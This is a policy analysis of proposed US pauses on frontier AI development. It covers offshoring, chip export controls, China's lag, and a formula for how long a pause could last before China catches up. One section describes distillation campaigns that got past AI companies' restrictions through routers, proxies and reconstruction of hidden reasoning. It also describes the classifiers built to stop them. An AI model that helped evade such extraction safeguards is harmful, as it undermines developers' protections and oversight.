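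Federal agencies usually take many months to draft a rule, collect comments and finish it. Both Sanders bills avoid that wait by stopping the work before the rules are written. According to Heffernan, the pause in the superintelligence bill would end only when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Bureaucratic delays in either step would therefore lengthen the pause. That may suit someone with the house-fire view, but a government that fears being overtaken needs a pause it can end quickly.

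Neither bill is likely to become law soon. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone voted. The incoming Democratic majorities are smaller than that, and many of their members do not support a pause.

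Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think countries should build the legal, technical and institutional means to halt AI development before anyone decides to use them. They call this an "off switch". They aim for an international halt, and list how international it has to be, and how soon, among the questions that still need research.

### What could move abroad

A domestic rule achieves less if the work continues somewhere else. Like Nora Belrose in 2023, the policy writer Anton Leicht expects in *Press Play To Continue* that compute, money and talent would regroup in places the pause doesn't cover. He adds that the work would then be beyond democratic control, and that one willing country would be enough to host it. That country could expect a great deal of investment, and its leaders might enjoy defying an unpopular America.

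Leicht does not estimate how much would move or how fast. Money can move in days, but people take longer unless they work remotely. Large data centres are slow to build and need a lot of electricity, so nobody could recreate the American industry elsewhere in a few months. The United States would therefore lose less to other countries during a short pause than during a long one.

If the rule applied only to sites on American soil, an American company could continue the work in data centres it owns or rents abroad. A rule that applied to all of a company's compute would prevent this, but the company might then sell its foreign subsidiary, or its staff might leave and start a new company. Congress could forbid American citizens to do this work overseas, but it could not bind foreign researchers who had gone home. Leicht credits Dean Ball with warning that a unilateral pause would have terrible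 consequences for Americans' rights and liberties, and policing where researchers may work would be an obvious example.

Chips are probably the most important thing that could move abroad. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander cites Institute for Progress calculations suggesting that selling advanced American chips to China would cut America's compute advantage from 10–30 times to about 2 times. During a pause, American developers would want fewer new chips, and chipmakers would look for other buyers. Without tight export controls, an American pause could therefore directly speed up China's AI development.

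The data-centre bill would address this by forbidding exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale training elsewhere, to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands. The United States has not passed such laws itself, and its closest allies would face the same ban as China until they passed them. Leicht objects that chip supply chains would migrate over time and that companies could gather the chips already abroad in one place. The bill would make some of this illegal because it covers re-exports and transfers within a country, but someone would have to detect violations.

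The United States has a poor record of enforcing its controls on chip exports. In 2025, Alexander put the Commerce Department's budget for policing them at about $50 million a year. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. In November 2026, members of both parties were pressing for stricter controls in the annual defence bill.

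Companies would have less reason to move abroad if a pause let them stay in business. If they had to use their compute to serve customers, they could keep their revenue and most of their staff. A construction ban would push new data centres abroad unless the export ban worked.

Work could also move into the Pentagon. The data-centre bill has no exemption for military projects, but Congress would face pressure to add one. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* calls the bill unilateral disarmament by a country already under cyberattack, and argues that Americans need to stay ahead in finding and fixing weaknesses in their systems. Anyone persuaded by this would want at least an exemption for cyber defence, which would allow work on models that are also good at exploiting the weaknesses they find.

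A narrow military exemption might do little harm. A broad one would let researchers and chips move from private companies to a government programme, where the public would know less about the work. Barnett and Scher consider an extreme version of this, in which the US government races to build advanced AI itself. They rate the risk of loss of control as high, the same as for lightly regulated private development, and the risk of war as higher. If they are right, a pause with a broad military exemption would give up the commercial benefits of AI without making anyone safer.

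### The cost of ordinary safety rules

Alexander wrote his article in reply to claims that safety rules would make America lose the race with China. He looked at three proposals under discussion in 2025: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a federal bill by Ball. These mostly require large companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks, and report what they find.

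Alexander estimated the cost from the budgets of two nonprofits that already do similar tests, guessing that METR spends $5 million a year and Apollo Research $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same, which is about 0.1% of a training run that might cost $25 billion or more. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the true figure about ten times higher, or 1%. He allowed another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. The combined 2% would reduce a tenfold American advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold.

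The estimate rests on guesses and a few private conversations, but even a large error would not change the comparison with a pause. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of compute, a 2% rise in cost shortens that lead by less than 1%, or about three to six days. A six-month pause could shorten it by up to six months, and by less if China slowed down too.

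The AI Futures Project's cap on research compute also goes far beyond ordinary regulation. If American companies had ten times China's compute but could spend only 5% of it on new capabilities, they would have half of China's total compute for that work. China also needs compute to serve customers, so the real gap would be smaller, but most of the American advantage in research would be gone. Alexander's figures are a good reason not to treat safety testing as a concession to China, but they don't support a one-sided pause, and he does not claim that they do.

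### Leicht's case against a pause

Shortly after Sanders introduced the data-centre bill, Leicht argued that people who are mainly worried about catastrophe should oppose a pause on safety grounds. He thinks AI development is going better than anyone had a right to expect. The limited supply of hardware has so far prevented sudden jumps in capability, several private companies share the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. If a pause broke up this industry, the one that replaced it might have none of these advantages.

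He also expects Congress to pass the wrong kind of pause. A treaty would take years, and politicians want something to show voters before the next primaries, so they would pass a domestic freeze and leave the rest for later. Its supporters would include people worried about jobs, electricity bills, the environment and the power of technology companies, all of whom have more political influence than people worried about extinction. Safety advocates would lose in negotiations over the details. They might get slower public releases, for example, but no limits on what companies do internally.

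Leicht thought the bill would most likely fail and damage other safety proposals in the process. He saw it as an idea from the fringes of both parties that moderates would attack to prove they were not against technology. His own plan starts with transparency and reporting rules, then builds up independent auditing, and adds stronger measures once audits show where they are needed.

Events since then have gone partly against him. Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported in March that most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea, and Democratic Senator John Fetterman refused to "help hand the lead in AI to China". But in November Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium (Merino, *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*, 2026). An ABC News poll found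 that 66% of Americans opposed building more data centres (cited in American Journal News, *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion*, 2026). The idea now has support beyond the fringe, but it is still far from a majority in Congress.

His warning about motives has held up better. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes a possible coalition concerned mostly with electricity bills, water, pollution and secret deals. Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia wants a moratorium in his state but would lift it for projects that cause none of these problems. A data centre could meet all his conditions and still be used to train a dangerous model. The economist Matt Hasan told the magazine that demanding accountability from the industry is different from being ready to halt construction nationwide.

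The AI Futures Project gives the best answer to Leicht, although it wasn't replying to him. The project agrees that an international pause would be better, but does not think America has to wait for one. It argues that China might follow the American example, and that practice with domestic rules would help negotiators design international ones. If China came close to taking the lead, American companies could speed up again. A slowdown would also give them time to secure their systems, and the project thinks that racing with today's poor security could let China obtain superhuman AI soon after America built it.

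This answer only works if the United States can restart quickly. That seems plausible if companies have spent the pause serving customers and have kept their chips, staff and income. It is much less plausible after a long construction ban, because investors may have gone elsewhere and new sites would take years to finish. Leicht's objections are therefore strongest against the data-centre moratorium, the kind of pause with the most visible support in Congress.

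## How much of China's progress depends on American work

Holly Elmore and the AI Futures Project expect an American slowdown to slow China too. Whether they are right depends on how far behind China is now and how far behind it would be if it could not learn from American systems.

### How far behind China is

The best-known measurement of how far Chinese models trail American ones comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines many test results into one score per model and measures how long Chinese models take to match American scores. Since 2023 the delay has averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a current figure of six and a half months.

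Epoch dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, argues that this understates the American lead. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk guesses that the true lead is about two months longer, or nine months in all. The date a model is ready for internal use matters more for a pause than its release date, since companies can use unreleased models to do AI research.

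Other measurements cover only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East, citing Epoch's work, that these are three to six months behind the best closed models. Mint's *America versus China* reports a Mozilla estimate of 4.4 months. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The institute's figure is for cyber tasks, although NDTV presents it as general.

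Figures for open-weight models are an imperfect guide to China's progress. Some of these models come from other countries, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, notes that Chinese labs seem to be moving towards keeping their best models private.

Some comparisons measure the gap in scores instead of months. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), an article from Russian state media, reports a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, citing Stanford University's AI Index. Even a small difference in score can take months to close. On Epoch's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, both from December 2025, differ by less than 5%.

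The gap also depends on the task. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the first Chinese model to top the coding leaderboard on Arena, a site that compares models head to head. Developers preferred it for jobs such as building websites and apps. But Faster, Please!'s *Down with American data centers! Up with Chinese AI!* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were still ahead on many broader measures, and places Kimi K3 at about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the month before. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, later claimed that its GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, by 84.5% to 83.8%. Nobody had independently verified this when Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* discussed it.

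By late November the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests it could reach nine months, because Chinese labs were finding it harder to rent advanced chips and to copy American models. On an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. Part of that difference came from a recent change to the index that slightly lowered Chinese models' scores.

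All the figures in months measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this lead from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which has to be forecast and can be very different. A Chinese lab that matches an American model from seven months ago might need a year to match today's, particularly if it has far fewer chips.

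### How drafting works

Chinese companies can keep the gap small by drafting, a term ChinaTalk borrows from cycling. A cyclist who rides close behind another meets less wind and can keep up with less effort.

Distillation is the best-documented form of this dependence. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it involves prompting one AI model to generate outputs that a developer can use to train another. Distillation has become more valuable as companies have shifted toward reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem repeatedly and the training strengthens whatever worked. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now use more than half of their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A developer who can record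 a finished model's solutions avoids much of this compute-intensive trial and error.

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. This is good evidence that distillation works, but weak evidence of how much China has gained from the United States, since both models belonged to DeepSeek. A small model can also learn more from a much stronger one than a large Chinese model can from a slightly better American one.

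Researchers can also copy ideas without access to the model that uses them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how ideas spread when researchers gossip, change jobs or reconstruct them from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with their own within months. Just knowing that something is possible can also help. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* relays one unnamed source's view that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. A pause would cut off new American ideas, but Chinese researchers could still use all the existing ones.

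Waiting also makes training materials cheaper. Frontier labs pay high prices for new specialised datasets and for reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic checks, such as a broken program and the tests it should pass. Vendors often sell the same material more widely and far more cheaply a few months later. In a hypothetical from ChinaTalk, one of two identical labs waits, pays a tenth of the price, gets the same training results and can spend the savings on something else. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese labs still buy such data and that China's own data industry is at a very early stage. During an American pause, the vendors would lose their best customers, so they might make less of this material or look for new customers in China.

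Theft could transfer much more than the other channels. Someone who stole a model's weights would have the entire model at once, even if the company had never released it. There is little public evidence of how often this happens. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed in August that federal agencies agree on security guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. A pause would leave existing models just as exposed, but it would give companies more time to secure them.

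### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. According to Toner, Anthropic identified over 16 million interactions from more than 24,000 accounts. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of those interactions and focused on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software largely by itself. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek. Just Security quotes OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from American models and used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

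Anthropic reported much larger numbers in September. It said five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba alone had exchanged 151 million in three months, mostly to learn software engineering and long tasks, while Xiaomi had collected its customers' coding sessions.

These figures come from a company that competes with the firms it accuses and wants Congress to act against them. They also count messages rather than measure what the Chinese models learned. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges the impact of the February campaigns very mixed. It argues that most distillation is fairly benign work in which a model helps to clean and refine existing data, but adds that nobody can easily tell how much use went undetected.

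Chinese and American critics also object to calling distillation an "attack". Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls it a widely accepted industry technique. *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites Elon Musk's court testimony that AI companies generally do it. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of wrongdoing, but it does not make China less dependent on American work. If everybody distils, the companies trailing the frontier presumably gain the most from it.

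American companies have become better at preventing distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers to flag attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests distillers are collecting 90–99% less data. OpenAI says its testers recovered hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts before the changes and under 1% afterwards. Anthropic has also begun charging for requests that Claude refuses, so failed attempts cost money. The Hindustan Times reports that the new measures might cost Anthropic about 5–7% of its revenue.

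Anthropic admits that the improvement may not last. Middlemen in China resell access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and outputs as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically when trained on the reconstructions. American companies find coding ability the hardest to protect, because a developer who uses Claude to write software can see which files it edits and which tests it runs, even if its reasoning stays hidden. A Chinese lab can train on those actions and check the resulting code by running it. Copying of coding ability may also be the most dangerous kind, because coding is the skill AI systems most need to help build their successors.

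### Turning chips into months

The most detailed estimate of China's dependence also comes from the Institute for Progress, and both ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours rely on it. The institute starts with compute, of which the top American labs have about 16 times as much as the Chinese labs, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on past gains from compute, this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute then estimates, from the scarce evidence on distillation, including DeepSeek's experiments, that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to what Epoch observes.

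The arithmetic is easier to follow in doublings. If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, then

lead from compute alone = 3.25 months × log₂(compute ratio)

Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, or 13 months. 80,000 Hours likens the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips. That is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

A rough check on the estimate is to subtract the observed lead from the lead predicted by compute. The remainder is the most that drafting could explain, unless something other than compute is also holding China back. The result depends heavily on the inputs. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a compute ratio of only five. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, which makes each doubling worth more than the institute's figures imply.

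| Assumption | Lead predicted from compute | Observed lead | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times the compute, public release dates | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 16 times the compute, ChinaTalk's longer lead | 13 months | 9 months | 4 months |
| 5 times the compute | 7.5 months | 6.5 months | 1 month |
| 10 times the compute, at Alexander's rate | 12–24 months | 6.5 months | 5.5–17.5 months |

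So drafting could be worth anything from one month to well over a year. Much of the disagreement about compute comes from people counting different things. 80,000 Hours says that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China but has about 16 times as much available to use, because Chinese companies buy, smuggle and rent American chips. A country's total also includes chips that its frontier labs never use.

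ChinaTalk concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. It also suggests that the true lead is two months longer than Epoch's figure and that drafting saves China more than 6.5 months, since distillation is only one part of it. Together, these adjustments imply a gap of more than 15 months without drafting, which is more than the institute's compute estimate can explain. These estimates could all be right if American labs also benefit from better staff or more experience. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft gives a similar but rougher estimate in the Hindustan Times, where he says the gap could almost double without distillation.

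### Slower development and later releases

ChinaTalk uses these estimates to examine two kinds of rule, less strict than a complete halt, that the United States might adopt alone. One would limit compute or automated research, and the other would require developers to hold finished models longer before release.

According to the newsletter, limits on compute and methods would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. By the doubling rule, American labs that gave up half their compute would lose about 3.25 of the 13 months that compute provides. The actual lead might shrink by only half as much, because a smaller lead would leave Chinese labs less to copy. It would fall from 6.5 months to about 4.9 if drafting always lets Chinese labs make up half of the lead from compute, or to 3.25 if drafting always lets them make up 6.5 months.

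This is encouraging for moderate limits but not for the strictest ones. A 95% cut in the compute for new capabilities would set American companies back by more than four doublings, or about 14 months, and erase their whole advantage from compute. The AI Futures Project's 5% cap would be somewhat milder, because companies already use much of their compute to serve customers.

Delaying the release of American models would probably reduce the United States' lead less than pausing their development. Suppose learning from American models saves Chinese labs six months, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months. Chinese labs would then go roughly six months without new American models to learn from, so the gap between the best systems on each side might hardly change. It could even grow, since American companies would keep developing models in private.

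If American companies waited longer to release their best models, Chinese releases could look to the public nearly level with American ones, even as the gap between the two countries' best models widened. That could create political pressure to end the delays even though they were working.

If American labs stopped completely, Chinese labs could go on learning from the last American models until they caught up, and after that they would have nobody to follow. The Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison would not hold in a complete halt, because Chinese labs have their own researchers and chips and could pass the last American model. But they would have to do their own trial and error, with a fraction of American labs' compute. How much this slowed them would largely determine how long the United States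 could safely stop.

mtslive's *America First* made a similar argument soon after Kimi K3 came out. It suggested that slowing American models alone might be nearly as effective as a global agreement, and much quicker to arrange. The author admits that this is speculation without much evidence behind it, and proposes measuring what share of each foreign model comes from the public capabilities of American ones.

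Measures against distillation weaken this argument, though they make the United States more secure. If American companies stopped nearly all copying, China would fall further behind, and the United States would have more time to pause before China caught up. But the pause would slow China less, because Chinese labs would already be working without American outputs. Someone who supports both policies would be double-counting if they credited each with the full benefit of cutting off distillation.

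### What Chinese labs can do for themselves

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that people have exaggerated how much distillation helps Chinese labs. He accepts that outputs from frontier models are a very efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but thinks distillation is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. If he is right, Chinese labs would lose a convenient shortcut in an American pause but otherwise continue much as before.

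Chinese labs have ideas of their own. AI Under Heaven credits them with leading the world in research on making models more efficient, and gives DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention as an example. American labs have adopted some Chinese techniques, according to mtslive. But this does not show that better methods could make up for China's lack of chips. Anthropic argues that finding such methods itself takes a lot of compute, because researchers have to run experiments. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since it wants tighter chip controls, but ChinaTalk cites Epoch's Anson Ho for much the same view.

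Distilled models can also be better than critics expect. A White House memorandum from April said that models built by unauthorised distillation do not match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, thinks this was true a few months earlier but is not always true now, and points to the cyber abilities of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. A developer can combine what it copies with its own training, so its model's abilities need not be limited to those of the American model.

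Kimi K3 made the case for Chinese independence look much stronger. Aqib Zakaria says in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that before its release, American observers had thought the United States was pulling further ahead in both the quality and the size of its models. Kimi K3, with over two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), made them doubt it. His colleague Jordan Schneider replied that it was still a "pre-Mythos" model, without the hacking ability that had made Anthropic's Mythos alarming. The release shows that a Chinese lab can build a very large and capable model, but not how the lab did it. mtslive is confident that Kimi K3 borrowed something from American models, and also that borrowing does not explain all of its abilities.

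The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models have consistently stayed a few months behind American ones since early 2025 because Chinese developers need that long to distil each American release. This is possible, but the gap would also be steady if both countries made their own discoveries and increased their compute at about the same rate, so we can't tell from the timing alone which explanation is right.

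The other way China could become independent is by making its own chips. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Chinese hardware is catching up, although Huawei's system for linking chips transfers data at less than half the rate of Nvidia's. Quantity is a bigger problem. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, so Huawei could fall further behind even if it makes more chips each year. Memory is also scarce, and 80,000 Hours says that only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year used memory made in China.

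For now, China depends on American hardware as well as American models. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented Nvidia servers. The US government has since tightened its rules on such rentals. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has delayed releases because it can't get enough advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. A pause on American development would not by itself cut off China's supply of chips, and could even increase it without tight export controls.

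China's other advantages seem unlikely to make up for this soon. Qian notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it cannot use the extra power for AI without chips and memory. She also cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. A long pause might lead more of them to leave, because labs that had stopped frontier research would be less attractive to people who want to do it.

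ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may eventually provide better evidence than these estimates. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thinks copying Claude could help China close the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. ByteDance can still read American papers and buy second-hand training data, so the ban tests only one way of relying on American work. But if its models keep pace with those of Chinese rivals that still distil, the Institute for Progress has probably overestimated how much distillation helps.

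## How long the United States could stop before being overtaken

The United States leads China by about seven months. If it stopped and Chinese labs kept their present speed, China would catch up in that time. But part of that speed comes from copying American work, and Chinese labs would have less to copy as they got closer. They would have to close the last part of the gap mostly through their own research. Catch-up time, the number of months a follower needs to draw level with a leader that has stopped, should therefore be longer than the lead.

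### The catch-up formula

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a preprint from November, works out how much longer. Call the gap in capability between the two countries G. Each month the follower advances by a fixed amount a through its own research, and drafting closes a fixed share δ of whatever gap remains. The follower's speed is therefore

a + δG

If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at that speed. Drafting does most of the work at first and then fades, because a fixed share of a smaller gap is a smaller amount. After t months the remaining gap is

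(G + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

where G is the gap on the day of the halt. Setting this to zero gives the time at which the follower draws level:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG/a

ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the follower's progress from drafting divided by its progress from its own research, as of the day of the halt. Drafting provides half of the follower's progress if u is 1 and four fifths if u is 4.

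To compare this with the lead, suppose that the follower had been keeping pace before the halt, so that the lead was steady. The lead in months is then the gap divided by the follower's speed, G/(a + δG), and dividing the catch-up time by it gives

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u

The ratio is 1 when there is no drafting and rises without limit as drafting becomes more important. For a seven-month lead, China would need 7 months to catch up if it did no drafting, about 9.7 months if drafting provided half of its progress, and about 14 months if drafting provided four fifths. (These three figures are applications of the formula and do not come from Gan.)

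In the last case, the first half of the gap would close in four and a half months, and the second half would take more than nine. American officials watching the test scores might conclude early on that the pause was going badly, even though most of the time before China caught up was still left. They could learn more by watching how fast Chinese labs were improving. That speed would be 40% lower by the time half the gap had closed, but it would not fall at all if the labs did no drafting. Officials could therefore use evidence from the pause to judge how long it could safely last, although major models come out months apart and the evidence might arrive late.

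### Where the 12 months come from

Gan's main example starts from a six-month lead and a catch-up time of 12 months. From these two figures, Gan calculates that the follower must get 81% of its initial progress from drafting. The 12 months comes from the AI Futures Project, which puts the lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Because Gan derives the 81% from the 12-month estimate, it can't also be evidence for that estimate.

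The inference is also sensitive to the length of the lead. With the simple formula and a 12-month catch-up time, drafting must provide 94% of the follower's progress if the lead is four months, 80% if it is six, and 58% if it is eight. Nobody measures the lead very precisely, and an error of two months either way around six would put the follower's own share of its progress anywhere from 6% to 42%.

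The AI Futures Project doesn't show how it arrived at its estimate of a year, but the Institute for Progress's estimates of drafting provide a rough check. They imply that China is 6.5 months behind now and would be 13 months behind if it had never learned from American models. During an American pause, Chinese labs would keep what they had already learned but would get little that was new, so the catch-up time probably lies between those figures. A year is near the top of that range.

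Gan presents the numbers as a scenario with a generic leader and follower, not as estimates for the United States and China. The scenario starts at the beginning of the takeoff period, when AI can already automate machine-learning engineering. From then on, each country's research speeds up as its models improve and its compute grows, but the simple formula leaves out this speedup. A pause that began today would start earlier, when AI automates less of the research.

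### What more Chinese compute would do

The most doubtful part of Gan's example is that the follower's own research goes only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top Chinese labs have about 6% as much compute as the top American ones, and the AI Futures Project has used a figure of 20%.

Gan also models followers with stronger research of their own, keeping the six-month lead and the follower's initial speed the same. The middle column below expresses that strength as compute, using Gan's assumption that four times the compute makes research twice as fast.

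| Follower's progress from drafting | Compute that would match its own research, as a share of the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1/58 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | about 1/14 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | about 1/6 | 7.6 months |
| None | 1/2 | 6.0 months |

If Chinese labs use their chips as well as American labs do, the real ratio is probably closest to the second or third row, and the United States would have about eight or nine months instead of 12. Chinese labs may do worse, because they have fewer advanced chips in each data centre and less experience with very large training runs. But anyone who relies on the 12-month figure should explain why China's own research is so much weaker than one would expect from its chips.

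With as much compute as the leader and no drafting, the follower would catch up in 4.4 months. This is less than the six-month lead because the follower would progress faster than the leader did. Compute doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, so the leader had only half as much when it was at the follower's present level.

The row for half the leader's compute applies if chip sales cut the American advantage to about twofold, as in the calculations that Scott Alexander cited. On Gan's figures, a follower with that much compute would catch up in six months, half the time in the main example. Relaxing export controls would therefore shorten the time the United States could pause before being overtaken.

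Growth in Chinese compute also matters if both countries pause. Suppose both stop at the start of Gan's scenario and the follower breaks the agreement in secret. The capability gap stays the same during the pause, but the follower keeps adding chips, so the longer it waits to cheat, the faster it catches up. It needs 12 months if it cheats at once, 8.6 months if it waits a year, and 5.7 months if it waits two. Inspectors who took ten months to discover the cheating would find it before the follower caught up only in the first case.

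### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader that slows down keeps adding to the gap while the follower closes it. If the leader advances by ν each month, the gap changes by

ν − a − δG

and moves towards a level of (ν − a)/δ, where the two sides balance. If ν is at least as large as a, that level is zero or more, and the follower never overtakes. If ν is smaller, the follower overtakes eventually, unless the leader reaches the end of the race first. So the leader has to go only as fast as the follower could go by itself, which may be much slower than the follower goes while drafting.

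The table applies this to a seven-month lead. The figures are again applications of Gan's formulas and do not appear in the paper.

| Chinese progress from drafting | Catch-up time if the US halts today | Slowest American speed at which China never overtakes | Catch-up time left after a year at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | Full speed | 1 month |
| Half | 9.7 months | Half speed | 5 months |
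| Four fifths | 14.1 months | One fifth of full speed | 10 months |

The last column shows why a shrinking lead matters even while the United States is still ahead. The leader can use its catch-up time for a later halt or to react if something goes wrong. If half of Chinese progress came from drafting, the United States could go at half speed indefinitely and stay ahead. But after a year at that speed, it would have only five months to notice a Chinese breakthrough, agree on a response and restart its own research. If restarting took three months, that would leave two months to notice the breakthrough and agree on what to do.

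In Gan's full scenario, the leader normally spends half of its compute on making models more capable. It could cut that share to about 0.86% and the follower would still never overtake it. If the leader cut the share to 0.5% and spent a quarter of its compute on safety research, the follower could overtake it after about 20 months.

The 0.86% threshold assumes the same weak follower. By Gan's formula, the threshold is half the ratio of the follower's compute to the leader's if both countries use their chips equally well. It would be about 3% if China had one sixteenth of American compute and 10% if it had one fifth. The AI Futures Project's proposed cap of 5% would keep the United States ahead in the first case but not necessarily in the second. Regulators would need a good estimate of Chinese research capacity to set such a cap with any confidence.

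Gan also calculates how small the reserve would become under different domestic rules. It starts at 12 months and falls to a low of 9.9 months even if the leader goes at full speed, because the follower's compute grows. If the leader spends 5% of its compute on capability research and 25% on safety, the low is 4.5 months. If researchers may use only older models to help them, it is 3.9 months. If regulators cap the monthly risk of catastrophe, it is 1.5 months, because the cap slows the leader most when its models are most capable, which lets the follower nearly catch up. The leader stays ahead under all these rules, but a reserve of 1.5 months is of little practical use.

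### Overtaken is not always beaten

A country can fall behind for a time and still reach the most advanced systems first. In one of Gan's examples, the United States pauses for 36 months while the follower works at full speed. The follower passes the level at which the United States paused after a year. But it then has no leader's progress to benefit from, and its own research runs at only 13% of the speed American research would at the same level. When the United States restarts, it uses the chips it accumulated over the three years and, in less than four months, reaches AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, ahead of the follower.

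This result holds only if American compute keeps growing throughout the pause, so it would not apply to a moratorium on data centres. It also depends on the follower being as weak as Gan assumes, and a restart that fast would carry its own dangers. Still, the result makes the 12-month limit less absolute. How bad it would be to pass that limit depends on what China could do with two years in the lead, and on whether the United States could restart at all.

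### Getting more time from chip controls and security

Less drafting can make the safe pause either shorter or longer, depending on the reason for it. If analysts found that Chinese labs draft less than previously thought, the estimated catch-up time would fall, because the labs must be doing more of the work themselves. If American companies stopped some of the drafting, the estimated catch-up time would rise.

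Gan tests three such changes against the 12-month example:

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| Drafting closes the gap at half the rate | 14.9 months |
| Its own research is a quarter slower | 13.5 months |
| Its research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months |

The first change represents better security, and the other two represent restrictions on hardware. Gan does not model the cost or feasibility of any of them. Slower growth in Chinese compute makes little difference within a year because its effect takes time to accumulate, but it would matter more in a longer pause.

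None of these changes would extend a one-year pause to five years. Even if all drafting stopped on the day of the halt, the United States could pause for only about 20 months before being overtaken, according to Gan's formula for a follower without drafting. Each measure would add a few months, and the United States would need several of them to gain much more.

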